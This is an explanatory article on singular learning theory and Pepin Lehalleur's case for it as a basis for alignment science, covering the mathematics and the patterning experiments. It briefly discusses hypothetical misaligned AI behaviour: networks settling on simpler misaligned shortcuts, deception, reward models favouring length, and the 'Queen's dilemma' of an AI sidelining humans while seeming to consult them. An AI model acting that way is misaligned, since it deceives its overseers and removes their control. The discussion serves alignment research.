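# Simon Pepin Lehalleur's case for singular learning theory as a basis for alignment science

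## What does Pepin Lehalleur argue, and where has he argued it?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It covers models in which many different internal settings give the same predictions. Almost all neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, are models of this kind. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer, belongs to a group of researchers who want to use the theory as a mathematical foundation for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

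Pepin Lehalleur argues that training data shape a network's behaviour through a series of steps. The data determine how well each possible setting of the network scores, and the scores across all settings form a landscape. Training moves the network through this landscape, whose shape governs which internal structure the network acquires, including the algorithms it runs and the way it represents things. That structure then determines what the network does in situations the data did not cover. Most current alignment methods intervene only at the first step, by changing the data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that a science of alignment has to understand every step. They draw on singular learning theory because it gives an exact account of how the landscape's shape steers learning, although for an idealised learner that differs from the networks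 engineers train.

The full sequence, ending with alignment, appears in that position paper, which he wrote with seven others. His solo writing covers less ground and is more guarded. Understanding the difference requires a few basic concepts, and a very small model is enough to introduce them.

### Learning in a model with two numbers

A simple model might multiply its input by one adjustable number, then multiply the result by another. These two numbers are its parameters; a large language model has billions. Suppose the data come from a process that multiplies every input by six and adds a little random noise. The loss is the model's average error on the data, measured here as the squared difference between its output and the recorded value. If both parameters are one, the model outputs one for an input of one, but the recorded value is roughly six, so the loss is high. If the parameters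 are two and three, the loss is close to zero.

Engineers usually lower the loss by stochastic gradient descent. They start from a random setting of the parameters. Then they pick a small random batch of examples, work out which slight change in the parameters would reduce the error on that batch, and make that change. They repeat this with new batches and end with a single setting.

Bayesian statisticians instead begin with a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each pair of numbers is before any data arrive. Each observation then shifts weight towards the pairs that predicted it well. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and to make a prediction the statistician averages the predictions of all pairs, weighted by the posterior. Watanabe proved his theorems about this second procedure, but the networks in use come from the first. Much of the dispute over the programme is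 about how far results for the second procedure apply to the first.

Two and three are of course not the only parameters that fit. One and six do equally well, as do a half and twelve, or minus two and minus three. The best settings form a curve, and one can slide along it without any change in the loss. Degeneracy is the name for this freedom. In a regular model, the kind that textbooks treat, there is one best setting and the loss curves upwards in every direction away from it. A model that lacks this property is singular, and our two-number model is about the simplest example there is. (It is also a tiny deep linear network, a neural network without the non-linear steps. Pepin Lehalleur later wrote a paper on networks of this type.)

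Generalisation is how well a trained model does on data it has not seen. In the two-number model, it doesn't matter which of the best settings training finds, because every pair on the curve gives the same answer to every input. In richer models, it can matter. For example, if all the training inputs are positive, a model might learn either "multiply by six" or "drop any minus sign, then multiply by six". Both rules have the same loss and give the same answers on all positive inputs, but on an input of minus one, the first gives minus six and the second gives six. Which rule the model has learned depends on its internals and can't be determined from its training loss.

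Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is "trying to do what a human wants it to do", a narrow sense usually called intent alignment. They set aside the question of whose wishes should count. The word "trying" makes generalisation especially important, because a system may do what its makers want on every training example and still be following some other rule that happens to agree with their wishes on those examples.

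### A geometer's route into machine learning

Pepin Lehalleur came to alignment from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He received his doctorate from the University of Zürich in 2015 under Joseph Ayoub, with a thesis on motives of commutative group schemes, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Simon Pepin Lehalleur* entry. A motive is, loosely, a common source for the many invariants that mathematicians attach to one such shape. The papers in the MaRDI portal's *Simon Pepin Lehalleur* list, which runs from 2016 to 2024, are pure mathematics, many of them on the motives of moduli spaces (spaces in which each point stands for a geometric object, such as a vector bundle on a curve). After posts in Berlin and Nijmegen, he joined the Korteweg-de Vries Institute, the University of Amsterdam's mathematics institute, in January 2023. It is the only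 affiliation he gives in the position paper of February 2025.

The learning coefficient connects this background to neural networks. In Watanabe's theory it measures the effective complexity of a singular model, and it is also an invariant of singularities that geometers had already studied for other reasons. A specialist in singularities can therefore contribute to the theory without first becoming a statistician or a programmer, and most of Pepin Lehalleur's contributions have been of this kind.

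### The 2023 workshop

In September 2023, eight months after Pepin Lehalleur arrived, Amsterdam hosted a four-day informal workshop on singular learning theory and its first uses in deep learning. The workshop's web page, the University of Amsterdam's *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023), is on his own site. It has no byline and uses "we" throughout, so it is best read as his presentation of a shared programme.

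The organisers begin the text by describing large trained networks as "black boxes" whose internal workings are almost impenetrable, and they note that the classical theories of statistics and optimisation have trouble explaining why these networks work at all. They trace these problems to the networks' layered structure and their degeneracy. Degeneracy also helps to explain another puzzle they raise. Many networks have enough parameters to classify their training data perfectly, which by the usual reasoning should mean that they have memorised noise, yet they do well on new examples. Several textbook results fail for such models, including that the data eventually identify a unique parameter and that the posterior settles into a bell curve around it. The two-number model shows why neither can hold, since its posterior can spread along a whole curve.

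Instead of these results, the organisers offer Watanabe's finding that the singularities of the loss largely control Bayesian learning, including how well the model predicts new data. They also point to phase transitions, in which the posterior moves from one kind of solution to another as the dataset grows, and which they say match what researchers observe in real deep-learning systems. They end the page with a hope for what they call developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's computational structure forms during training. At the time, this was a plan supported by a few small results.

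The more detailed programme, the University of Amsterdam's *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023), is much more cautious about the phase transitions. It sets aside an afternoon for how to get from transitions in the Bayesian posterior to those seen under stochastic gradient descent, and describes this as "very much an unfinished story". Pepin Lehalleur had four of the ten talks: on regular and singular models, on measuring degeneracy, on the main results of the theory, and on phase transitions as a form of internal model selection, where the posterior passes from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex and more accurate one. The last day's discussion topics include whether the theory sheds any light on generalisation out of distribution, that is, on data of a different kind from the training data. The programme does not answer this question, though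 out-of-distribution generalisation is the case that matters for alignment, and the minus sign example is an instance of it.

Neither document mentions alignment. Someone who knew only these two texts would take the subject to be the explanation of deep learning.

### The lectures of April 2024

Pepin Lehalleur's slides of 2 April 2024, *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024), show most clearly what he is prepared to say in his own name. The first third or so covers the geometry of singularities, which is his own field. When he reaches the statistics, he jokingly warns, "I am not a statistician", and asks his audience to treat everything from that point on as a noisy sample of the underlying mathematical facts. The warning is also accurate, because he reports the rest, including everything that bears on neural networks, from the work of others. He credits the applications in machine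 learning to the mathematician Daniel Murfet and a list of Murfet's collaborators.

Pepin Lehalleur also acknowledges the theory's limitations in the slides. Its main formulas describe what happens as the amount of data grows without bound, and he asks what we can learn from them about datasets of realistic size. They also assume that the model's predictions vary very smoothly with its parameters, which is false for networks that use the rectified linear unit, a popular component whose response has a kink. He advises pretending that the condition holds closely enough, because doing so seems to work. Only the last three of the 71 slides cover machine learning proper, and alignment is again absent. In those three, he describes the aim of developmental interpretability as tracking changes in the local geometry of the loss during stochastic gradient descent, and he presents the estimated learning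 coefficient as "a first tool" for doing so.

### The paper with Rimányi, and remarks on forums

Before the position paper, Pepin Lehalleur had written one full research paper on the subject, with the mathematician Richárd Rimányi. They began it in the spring of 2024 at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, during a special semester on geometry unrelated to AI. In *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, which appeared that November, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) ask in how many ways a chain of matrices can multiply to a given matrix. For a deep linear network, this amounts to asking which parameters are best, just as one might ask which pairs multiply to six in the two-number model. The statistician Miki Aoyagi had already calculated the learning coefficient of these networks, but her formula was complicated, and they started the project to understand it. They find a much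 simpler expression and conclude that deep linear networks are only "mildly singular".

This paper is the most solid item in the record and the furthest from alignment. The paper notes that its results describe the bottom of the loss landscape and do not bear directly on how gradient descent gets there.

Pepin Lehalleur has commented more freely online. A post on the forum LessWrong relays remarks he made on the developmental interpretability community's Discord server about how well the theory fits networks as engineers train them. In his own comments on LessWrong, he tentatively compares singular models to a magnet at the exact temperature where it loses its magnetisation. At that temperature, the magnet's fluctuations become unusually large and stop following a bell curve, and something similar happens to the posterior of a singular model. He writes that he would love to treat singular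 models as systems poised at such a point, but does not really know what to do with the idea.

Elsewhere he questions a proposal to study networks with the methods of quantum field theory. He imagines seeing a tiger the way we see a network, as a mass of chemical readings from tiny volumes in scrambled order, and trying to predict its behaviour. He asks whether the proposed method could get past the tiger's overall thermodynamics to its cells and tissues, and how it would "put the tiger back together". He adds that he does not know whether any existing interpretability method would get far with this task. That must include the methods of singular learning theory, the first of which summarises the surroundings of a parameter setting in one number.

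### The position paper of February 2025 and after

Pepin Lehalleur first takes up alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. He is listed first of its eight authors and is marked as an equal contributor with Jesse Hoogland and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. Murfet is the last and corresponding author. Four of the eight, including Hoogland but not Pepin Lehalleur, list an affiliation with Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit.

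The paper does not separate his contributions from those of his co-authors, so its claims about deception, human values and the history of technology cannot be credited to him personally. Its mathematical core is easier to connect to him, because he had lectured on its central example, internal model selection, at the workshop seventeen months earlier. The paper draws a new warning from this example, that if the simpler solution is misaligned, learning may settle on it for a time, even when unlimited data would single out the aligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give singular learning theory a more modest role than sole foundation, concluding that an approach grounded in the theory, interpretability research and careful experiment "may offer our best hope".

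Hitchcock and Hoogland have since used this mathematical work in *From Global to Local* (July 2025). To check methods for estimating a network's complexity, they needed networks whose true complexity they knew. Aoyagi's result gave them the correct value for deep linear networks as a whole, but it did not show which parameters attain that value or what the value is elsewhere. For that, they used the geometry that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi had set out. An undated lecture abstract, Rimányi's *On a geometric problem of machine learning*, describes how geometry helps to determine the learning coefficient of these networks, and credits the work jointly to Rimányi, Pepin Lehalleur and J. Koncki.

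## How do singularities control what a Bayesian model learns?

Pepin Lehalleur builds his lectures around the relative entropy K(w), a function of the model's parameters w. The learning coefficient is a property of this function. If q(x) is the probability that the real process produces an observation x, and p(x|w) is the probability that the model with parameters w gives to x, then K(w) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data from the real process. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at w reproduces the process. One can think of it as the loss minus the part that no model could avoid, which comes from unpredictable noise. When the noise follows a bell curve, K is proportional to the mean squared difference between the true function and the model's function.

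For the two-number model, with parameters a and b, K is a constant times (ab − 6)², so its zero set, the set of optimal parameters, is the curve ab = 6. Neural networks are rarely regular either, because they have symmetries. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so a network with one optimal setting has others.

### Measuring the room around the best settings

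Suppose the true multiplier is zero. Then K is a²b² up to a constant, and its zero set is the two axes, which cross at the origin. Real networks contain many such crossings. As *From Global to Local* points out, if all the weights coming into a unit are zero, the weights going out of it can take any value, and vice versa. By contrast, a model with K = a² + b², a bowl whose only zero is the origin, is regular.

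Let V(ε) be the area of the part of the square [−1, 1]² where K is at most ε. For the bowl, this part is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. For the cross, integration gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, which is about seven hundred times as large. If we make ε a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of a hundred, but the cross's area shrinks only by a factor of about seven.

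The same pattern holds for every function K that the theory covers. As ε goes to zero, the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A small λ means that a lot of parameter space lies close to optimal. With d parameters λ can't exceed d/2, which is its value for a regular model.

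Measuring the volume only in a small neighbourhood of one optimal setting gives the local learning coefficient there. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the local ones. At each point on the curve ab = 6, K stays at zero in one direction and grows quadratically in another, so λ is 1/2 everywhere. More generally, if the optimal set is smooth and K curves upwards in every direction leading away from it, λ is half the set's codimension (the number of parameters minus the set's dimension). The cross has the same λ as the curve, and its extra logarithm comes from the crossing point.

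### Reading λ off a resolution

The volume formula defines λ but is hard to use when the optimal set has cusps or many branches that meet. The calculation is easy when K is a monomial, a product of powers of the coordinates. Then λ is one divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of coordinates with that exponent, so a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved resolution of singularities, a theorem that reduces all other cases to this one. It applies to analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. For each such function, the theorem gives a new space and a map from it to the original space. On the new space, the function looks locally like a monomial times a factor that never vanishes. The map is one-to-one away from the zero set.

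For the bowl K = a² + b², we can substitute a = u and b = uv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (a, b). Then K becomes u²(1 + v²), and since 1 + v² is never zero, only the factor u² affects λ. But the new coordinates distort area. They send the whole line u = 0 to the single point a = b = 0 and shrink a small rectangle near that line by a factor of |u|, which we have to include when we calculate λ. If K contains u to the power k and the area factor contains u to the power h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest contribution. Here k = 2 and h = 1, so λ = 1, as before.

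*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the known result that ordinary analytic changes of coordinates do not change λ. Stretching or rotating the parameters therefore does not affect λ, although it would change the curvature of K.

Worse singularities need several such substitutions in a row. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) gives λ = 5/6 for the cusp y² − x³. This function can be negative but a relative entropy can't, so we square it, which halves λ to 5/12. The optimal set is still a curve, and a smooth curve would have λ = 1/2, so the sharp point lowers λ slightly.

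Geometers have mostly studied λ over the complex numbers, but statisticians need its value over the real numbers, which can differ. For x² + y² + z², the real value is 3/2 and the complex value is 1, because the equation x² + y² + z² = 0 has a surface of solutions over the complex numbers. Pepin Lehalleur asked in 2024 which parts of the complex theory carry over to the real numbers. Jaudon gives examples in which some of the complex theory's more rigid properties fail there.

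Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but computing one explicitly is generally impractical, according to Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026). Their paper, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, presents what they believe is the first algorithm that finds the exact local λ for every polynomial in two variables. For large networks, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

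### What Watanabe proved

After n observations, the posterior weight of a setting w, before normalisation and up to a factor common to all settings, is its prior weight times exp(−nKₙ(w)). Here Kₙ is the relative entropy as estimated from the n observations. Pretend for a moment that Kₙ equals K. Settings with K far above 1/n have then lost almost all their weight, and settings with K far below 1/n have kept almost all of it. So the total weight is roughly V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Take minus the logarithm, restore the loss of the best settings, and you have Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

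F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

L is the loss of an optimal setting on the data, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit, and the second measures complexity. The prior affects only the remainder, as long as it gives some weight to every optimal setting.

Treating Kₙ as if it were K skips the hard part. Kₙ fluctuates around K, and close to the optimal set the fluctuations are as large as K itself. Watanabe moved the problem to the resolved space, where he could divide the fluctuations by the square root of K and show that, suitably scaled, they converge to a well-behaved random function.

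Watanabe also proved that the expected generalisation error is λ/n to leading order. The generalisation error is the relative entropy between the true process and the posterior-averaged prediction. On average, it equals the rise in free energy from one more observation, minus the loss that even a perfect model would have. The λ log n term in the free energy therefore suggests the result, since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. For a regular model with d parameters, the error is d/(2n).

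In a regular model, every additional parameter makes prediction worse by 1/2n. In a singular model, the penalty depends on λ, which may stay the same or even fall as parameters are added. Pepin Lehalleur puts this more boldly on a slide, writing that "singular models generalize better!" This is right when they are compared with a regular model that has the same number of parameters and fits the truth equally well. A regular model with far fewer parameters can still do better, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network has a small λ.

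λ also depends on the data distribution, because K does. Pepin Lehalleur regards this as a strength of the theory, since the same model really does generalise differently on different problems. It also means that we can almost never know λ exactly, as the true distribution is the very thing we are trying to learn.

### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are one of the few families of models for which mathematicians know λ. Their optimal settings are the chains of matrices that multiply to a given target. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that λ for these networks is half the codimension of the set of optimal settings.

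The smallest interesting case has two 2×2 matrices, A and B, and a target of zero. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) lists three ways for AB to be zero. A may be zero or B may be zero, each of which imposes four conditions. Both may instead have rank at most one, with A mapping everything B produces to zero, which imposes three. The codimension is the smallest of these counts, three, and λ is 3/2. A regular model with eight parameters would have a λ of 4.

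In this case, the local coefficient is 2 near a setting with A zero and B invertible, and 3/2 near a typical pair of rank-one matrices. Both kinds of setting fit perfectly, but the posterior share of the first kind falls roughly as 1/√n as the number of data points n grows. This shift doesn't change the predictions here, because both kinds compute the zero function, but it can matter when the solutions compute different functions.

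To find the codimension for longer chains, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use the fact that a change of basis in any layer keeps a zero product zero. Such changes divide all possible chains into finitely many families, which one can tell apart by the ranks of the partial products. The task is then to find the largest family whose product is zero, and this becomes a small optimisation problem over whole numbers. For 10×10 matrices with target zero, their formula gives these values:

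| Matrices in the chain | Parameters | λ of a regular model of that size | λ of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 27.5 |

A single matrix is a regular model. Adding layers lowers λ until the chain has ten matrices, after which more layers don't change it. With 20 matrices, λ is 27.5 and the expected error is about 36 times smaller than an estimate based on the parameter count. Adding width instead raises λ, roughly with the square of the width. λ also depends on the target. If the target is an invertible matrix, the product has to match all 100 entries, and λ is 50 at every depth.

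Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that λ can also fall with depth in some non-linear networks. These networks use powers such as x² as their non-linear step and repeat the same weights in each layer, so they have just two parameters.

When the target is zero, λ does not depend on the order of the layer widths. For example, chains with widths (2, 3, 2, 3), (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 3, 2) have 18, 19 and 21 parameters respectively, but all three have λ = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this with tools from topology. They expect an elementary algebraic proof exists but don't have one.

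Deep linear networks are only "mildly singular" because their λ always equals half the codimension of the optimal set, which is the upper limit for any relative entropy K. The limit exists because K can't go below zero, so it rises from the optimal set no faster than quadratically. Where it rises more slowly, more of the nearby parameters are almost optimal, and λ is smaller. For K = a² + b⁴, the optimal set is a single point with codimension two, so the limit is 1, but λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. For deep linear networks, the dimension of the optimal set alone determines λ, so it can be found without resolving a singularity.

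The proof shows that the formula for the codimension matches Aoyagi's formula for λ, so it relies on her calculation and does not separately explain why the limit is reached. The match also makes deep linear networks a fairly easy test case. *From Global to Local* warns that they do not show the full range of degeneracy possible in other models.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved their theorem for the smallest λ over the whole optimal set. In 2024 they wrote that they expected the same rule to hold locally, around every optimal setting, and that they planned to return to the question. The later work with Koncki addresses other questions. Koncki and Rimányi describe the largest pieces of the zero-product set for any sequence of widths, while the earlier paper did this only for widths that steadily rise or fall. Rimányi's lecture abstract on the joint work of all three concerns the learning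 coefficient of the model and does not mention the local question. *From Global to Local* states a local formula as a theorem for networks whose layers all have the same width. The formula agrees with what Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected, but their rule remains a conjecture for unequal widths.

### The premises

Watanabe's theorems require K to be analytic, but K is not analytic for networks with rectified linear units. Pepin Lehalleur advises treating K as analytic anyway, but he also mentions a more difficult option, rebuilding the theory on a geometry that allows functions made of analytic pieces. He calls this technically daunting but thinks the basic ingredients are available.

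The theorems as stated here also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is hardly credible for a language model trained on human writing. Without this assumption, one can subtract the lowest value of K so that the best available setting counts as zero, but Pepin Lehalleur notes that the formulas can then fail. Watanabe recovers them under an extra condition, roughly that settings with nearly the best loss must also give nearly the same probabilities to individual observations as the best setting does. This excludes, for example, a model with two equally good approximations that make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe have begun to treat such cases, but Pepin Lehalleur says there is "still a lot to do". Recent work often still assumes that K is analytic and that the model contains the true distribution, as *Upper Bounds for Local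 Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) does.

The observations must also be independent of one another, which successive words in a text are not. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the extension to dependent data as an open direction.

Finally, the formulas hold in the limit as n goes to infinity. Pepin Lehalleur argues that at realistic sizes the singular theory is often more accurate, even for a model that is technically regular. For example, K = a² + b⁴ + 0.0001b² has a single minimum with positive curvature, so λ is 1 in the limit. But the last term outweighs b⁴ only when |b| is below 0.01, where both terms are tiny, so up to roughly a hundred million observations the model behaves as though λ were 3/4. He also cites experiments on small models in which the predictions hold at reasonable n. Watanabe's proofs contain bounds for every n, but as far as Pepin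 Lehalleur knew in 2024, nobody had applied them.

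## Why would this matter for alignment?

Watanabe's theorems are about prediction, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use them for only part of their case. The core of it is three premises and a conclusion, none of which mentions singularities:

1. Two networks can have the same training loss and still compute their answers by different internal algorithms.
2. Those algorithms determine what each network does on inputs unlike its training data.
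3. Current alignment methods work mainly by changing the training data, so they influence the algorithms only indirectly.
4. Testing a network's behaviour therefore cannot, by itself, give assurance that the network is safe.

The minus sign example was a small case of different algorithms having equal loss. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, explains why it is hard to tell such algorithms apart by inspecting the parameters. Each parameter in a classical model has a fixed role, so its value helps to explain the model's answers. Because the roles are not fixed in a singular model, checking its parameters does not reveal whether it has learned what its designer intended.

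Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the position that people can describe a network's internals as algorithms and predict its behaviour from the description. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that a network's internals produce all its outputs. They grant that nobody has yet worked out the link between algorithms and behaviour mathematically. They expect the algorithms to be messy, more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb than ordinary software.

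Developers currently fine-tune models on examples of good behaviour, train them on human preferences between answers, or have them revise their answers according to a written constitution. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that these are ordinary training techniques with different data. Reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and a better-behaved assistant when it comes from human preferences. Experiments also provide evidence that data affect what kind of mechanism forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Chan and colleagues, who found that small transformers learned to pick up new tasks from examples in their input only when the training data came in bursts and included many rare classes. When the same content was evenly spread, the models stored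 the answers in their weights instead.

The conclusion about testing follows from the premises, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that alignment requires understanding how data shape structure. Assurance might also come from limiting what a system can do, and someone who wants a theory of generalisation could choose a different one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), for example, starts from a similar view of the problem but extends a different branch of learning theory. It treats safety requirements as proxies for what people want, and studies how many of them a learner must see before it does well on the rest.

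### When the simpler solution wins

Singular learning theory adds a further worry, that internal model selection may favour a misaligned solution. Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. The solution v is accurate and complex, while u is simpler but has a slightly higher loss. By the free energy formula, the region around u has free energy of about nL(u) + λ(u) log n, and the region around v has about nL(v) + λ(v) log n. The posterior puts more weight on the region with the lower free energy. Write ΔL for the amount by which u's loss exceeds v's, and Δλ for the amount by which v's learning coefficient exceeds u's. Then u has more weight as long as

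n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

The left side grows with n, so u leads at first and v eventually overtakes it.

With Δλ = 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right side is 1,000 and the switch comes at about n = 9,100. The odds shift abruptly, from about 100 to 1 for u at 8,600 observations to over 100 to 1 for v at 9,650.

Now suppose that the two solutions differ only on one input in a million, where u's loss is higher by one. The gap is then 0.000001, and the switch comes near 190 million observations, only about 190 of which are inputs on which u and v differ. If such inputs made up one in a hundred of the data, and λ stayed the same, 9,100 observations would be enough. So a rare situation can matter a great deal after deployment and still have almost no influence on which solution is favoured. If the losses are exactly equal, the switch never comes, and the odds in favour of u keep growing with more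 data.

These figures leave out the log log terms and the constants in the free energy. A constant of 5 in u's favour would delay the first switch by about 560 observations, but in a real network the constants could be much larger. Changing the prior can also delay a switch or remove it, as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Finally, the calculation describes a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently.

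Watanabe regards these jumps as themselves an alignment problem, because they make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. He lists two other alignment problems that come from singularities. The role of the parameters is unclear, and designers can't use the prior to express what they know or want, because single parameters have no concrete meaning. He doesn't suggest avoiding singular models, since the same singularities help them predict well.

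### Is the misaligned solution the simpler one?

The theorem does not require u to be the misaligned solution. If the aligned solution were simpler, the same bias would favour it. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues that the position paper cites, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised its training tasks.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give several reasons to fear that misaligned solutions will often be simpler than aligned ones, though most of these are arguments rather than evidence. Human values involve many contingent rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model may need a lot of structure to represent them accurately. A shortcut that complies with the rules on most training inputs may need much less. Another reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that strategies such as acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. If such a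 strategy appears throughout the training data, a network may learn it as one deep pattern. The paper also mentions Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", in which a very capable AI might learn from its data that humans are comparatively poor decision-makers, and then sideline them while still appearing to consult them.

The paper does cite evidence that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo. This suggests that the training makes only shallow changes, but it doesn't show which solution is simpler. Reward models provide somewhat closer evidence. Developers train them on human preferences to score answers, then use the scores to train a language model. Work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) found that people chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong link between length and score. This looks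 like a shortcut, but connecting it to the theory would also require showing that the length rule has a lower λ than a proper judgement of quality.

### Agents that shape their own data

In the position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors admit that their theory does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train models. Watanabe's theorems assume independent observations from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so the model affects the data it is trained on.

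Elliott and colleagues, who include two of the position paper's authors, have since closed part of the gap. They replace the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The data are whole episodes, possibly generated by earlier versions of the agent, and each episode is weighted according to how likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it. With these changes, they prove a version of the free energy formula.

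Their proof requires that no episode can turn out better than the optimal policy's expected reward from the same starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are partly random. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the proof needs an additional condition that has to be checked in each case. This restriction is important because the misaligned solution in the alignment argument is only locally optimal.

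They also trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The networks typically began by moving up or left at random. Later they headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally they went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimated λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Stopping training in the second stage would have produced an agent that headed for the corner rather than the cheese, and that agent was measurably simpler than the final one. This is direct evidence for the worry, but the simpler policy was easy to guess in this setting. It is much harder to guess whether honesty or deception is simpler in a large language model.

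### Learning to read and learning to write

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two research programmes. The first is interpretability, or "learning to read", which would connect existing tools for finding structure in networks to a mathematical theory of generalisation. The second is patterning, or "learning to write", which means choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure. Hoogland compares the long-term hope to materials science, where researchers can sometimes start from a list of properties and work out how to make a substance with them.

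Patterning was only a proposal when the position paper appeared. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet, who co-wrote that paper, turned it into a method in *Patterning* (2026). The method starts from susceptibilities, which measure how some property of the model, such as the λ of one solution, would respond if a particular training example counted slightly more. Researchers can estimate a susceptibility without retraining by sampling many parameter settings near the trained one and checking whether the settings that do badly on the example also score high on the property. If they do, giving the example more weight will lower the property, because it shifts the posterior away from those settings.

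Let χ be the table of all these susceptibilities, with a row for each property and a column for each example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples then changes the properties by roughly

dμ = χ dh

Patterning runs this backwards. One chooses the change dμ that one wants and calculates the smallest dh that would produce it.

In the first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. They identified the words in the training text most closely tied to the circuit and multiplied their weight in the loss by zero, one, two or four, training four models for each choice. The circuit hardly formed at zero, and higher weights made it form earlier and more strongly. However, it is unsurprising that a model fails to learn a pattern left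 out of the loss. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

In the second, more informative experiment, a network had to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, so a network can get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, since a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

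Wang and Murfet compared susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule and found two kinds of string that affected them differently. They then built two new datasets, each with many more strings of one kind, and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings (correct except for two extra closing brackets) | 0.004 |
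| More "almost equal" strings (counts differ by two) | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings added, all 100 networks learned to count. Both rules reject these strings, so the extra data was consistent with both, yet it determined which one the networks learned. As planned, the estimates of λ rose for the nesting solution and hardly changed for the counting one.

The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ for counting. They shifted the results in the intended direction, but did so by lowering λ for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on tiny changes. The experiment also had no dataset chosen by a simpler method for comparison, so we can't tell how much the susceptibilities added to what a thoughtful person might have tried.

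In September, Wang and colleagues used patterning to try to correct a reward model with 9 billion parameters that favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They reweighted about 74,500 training pairs and retrained the model. On test questions where the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the model got worse on questions where the right answer was longer or more formatted. Accuracy fell most, by 44 points, on the easy version of questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The team traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause by experiment.

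So the method works beyond toy models, and its side effects can be explained, at least in this case. But the target came from the same benchmark that measured the improvement. A rival method, SteerRM, has gained up to 13.2 points on the same kind of question without changing any training data, by suppressing formatting features inside a model while it runs.

### Could trial and error be enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that alignment may not need theory, because machine learning has come this far with very little and practical methods may continue to work. They reply that engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering, but boilers exploded as pressures rose, and making engines safe eventually required thermodynamics.

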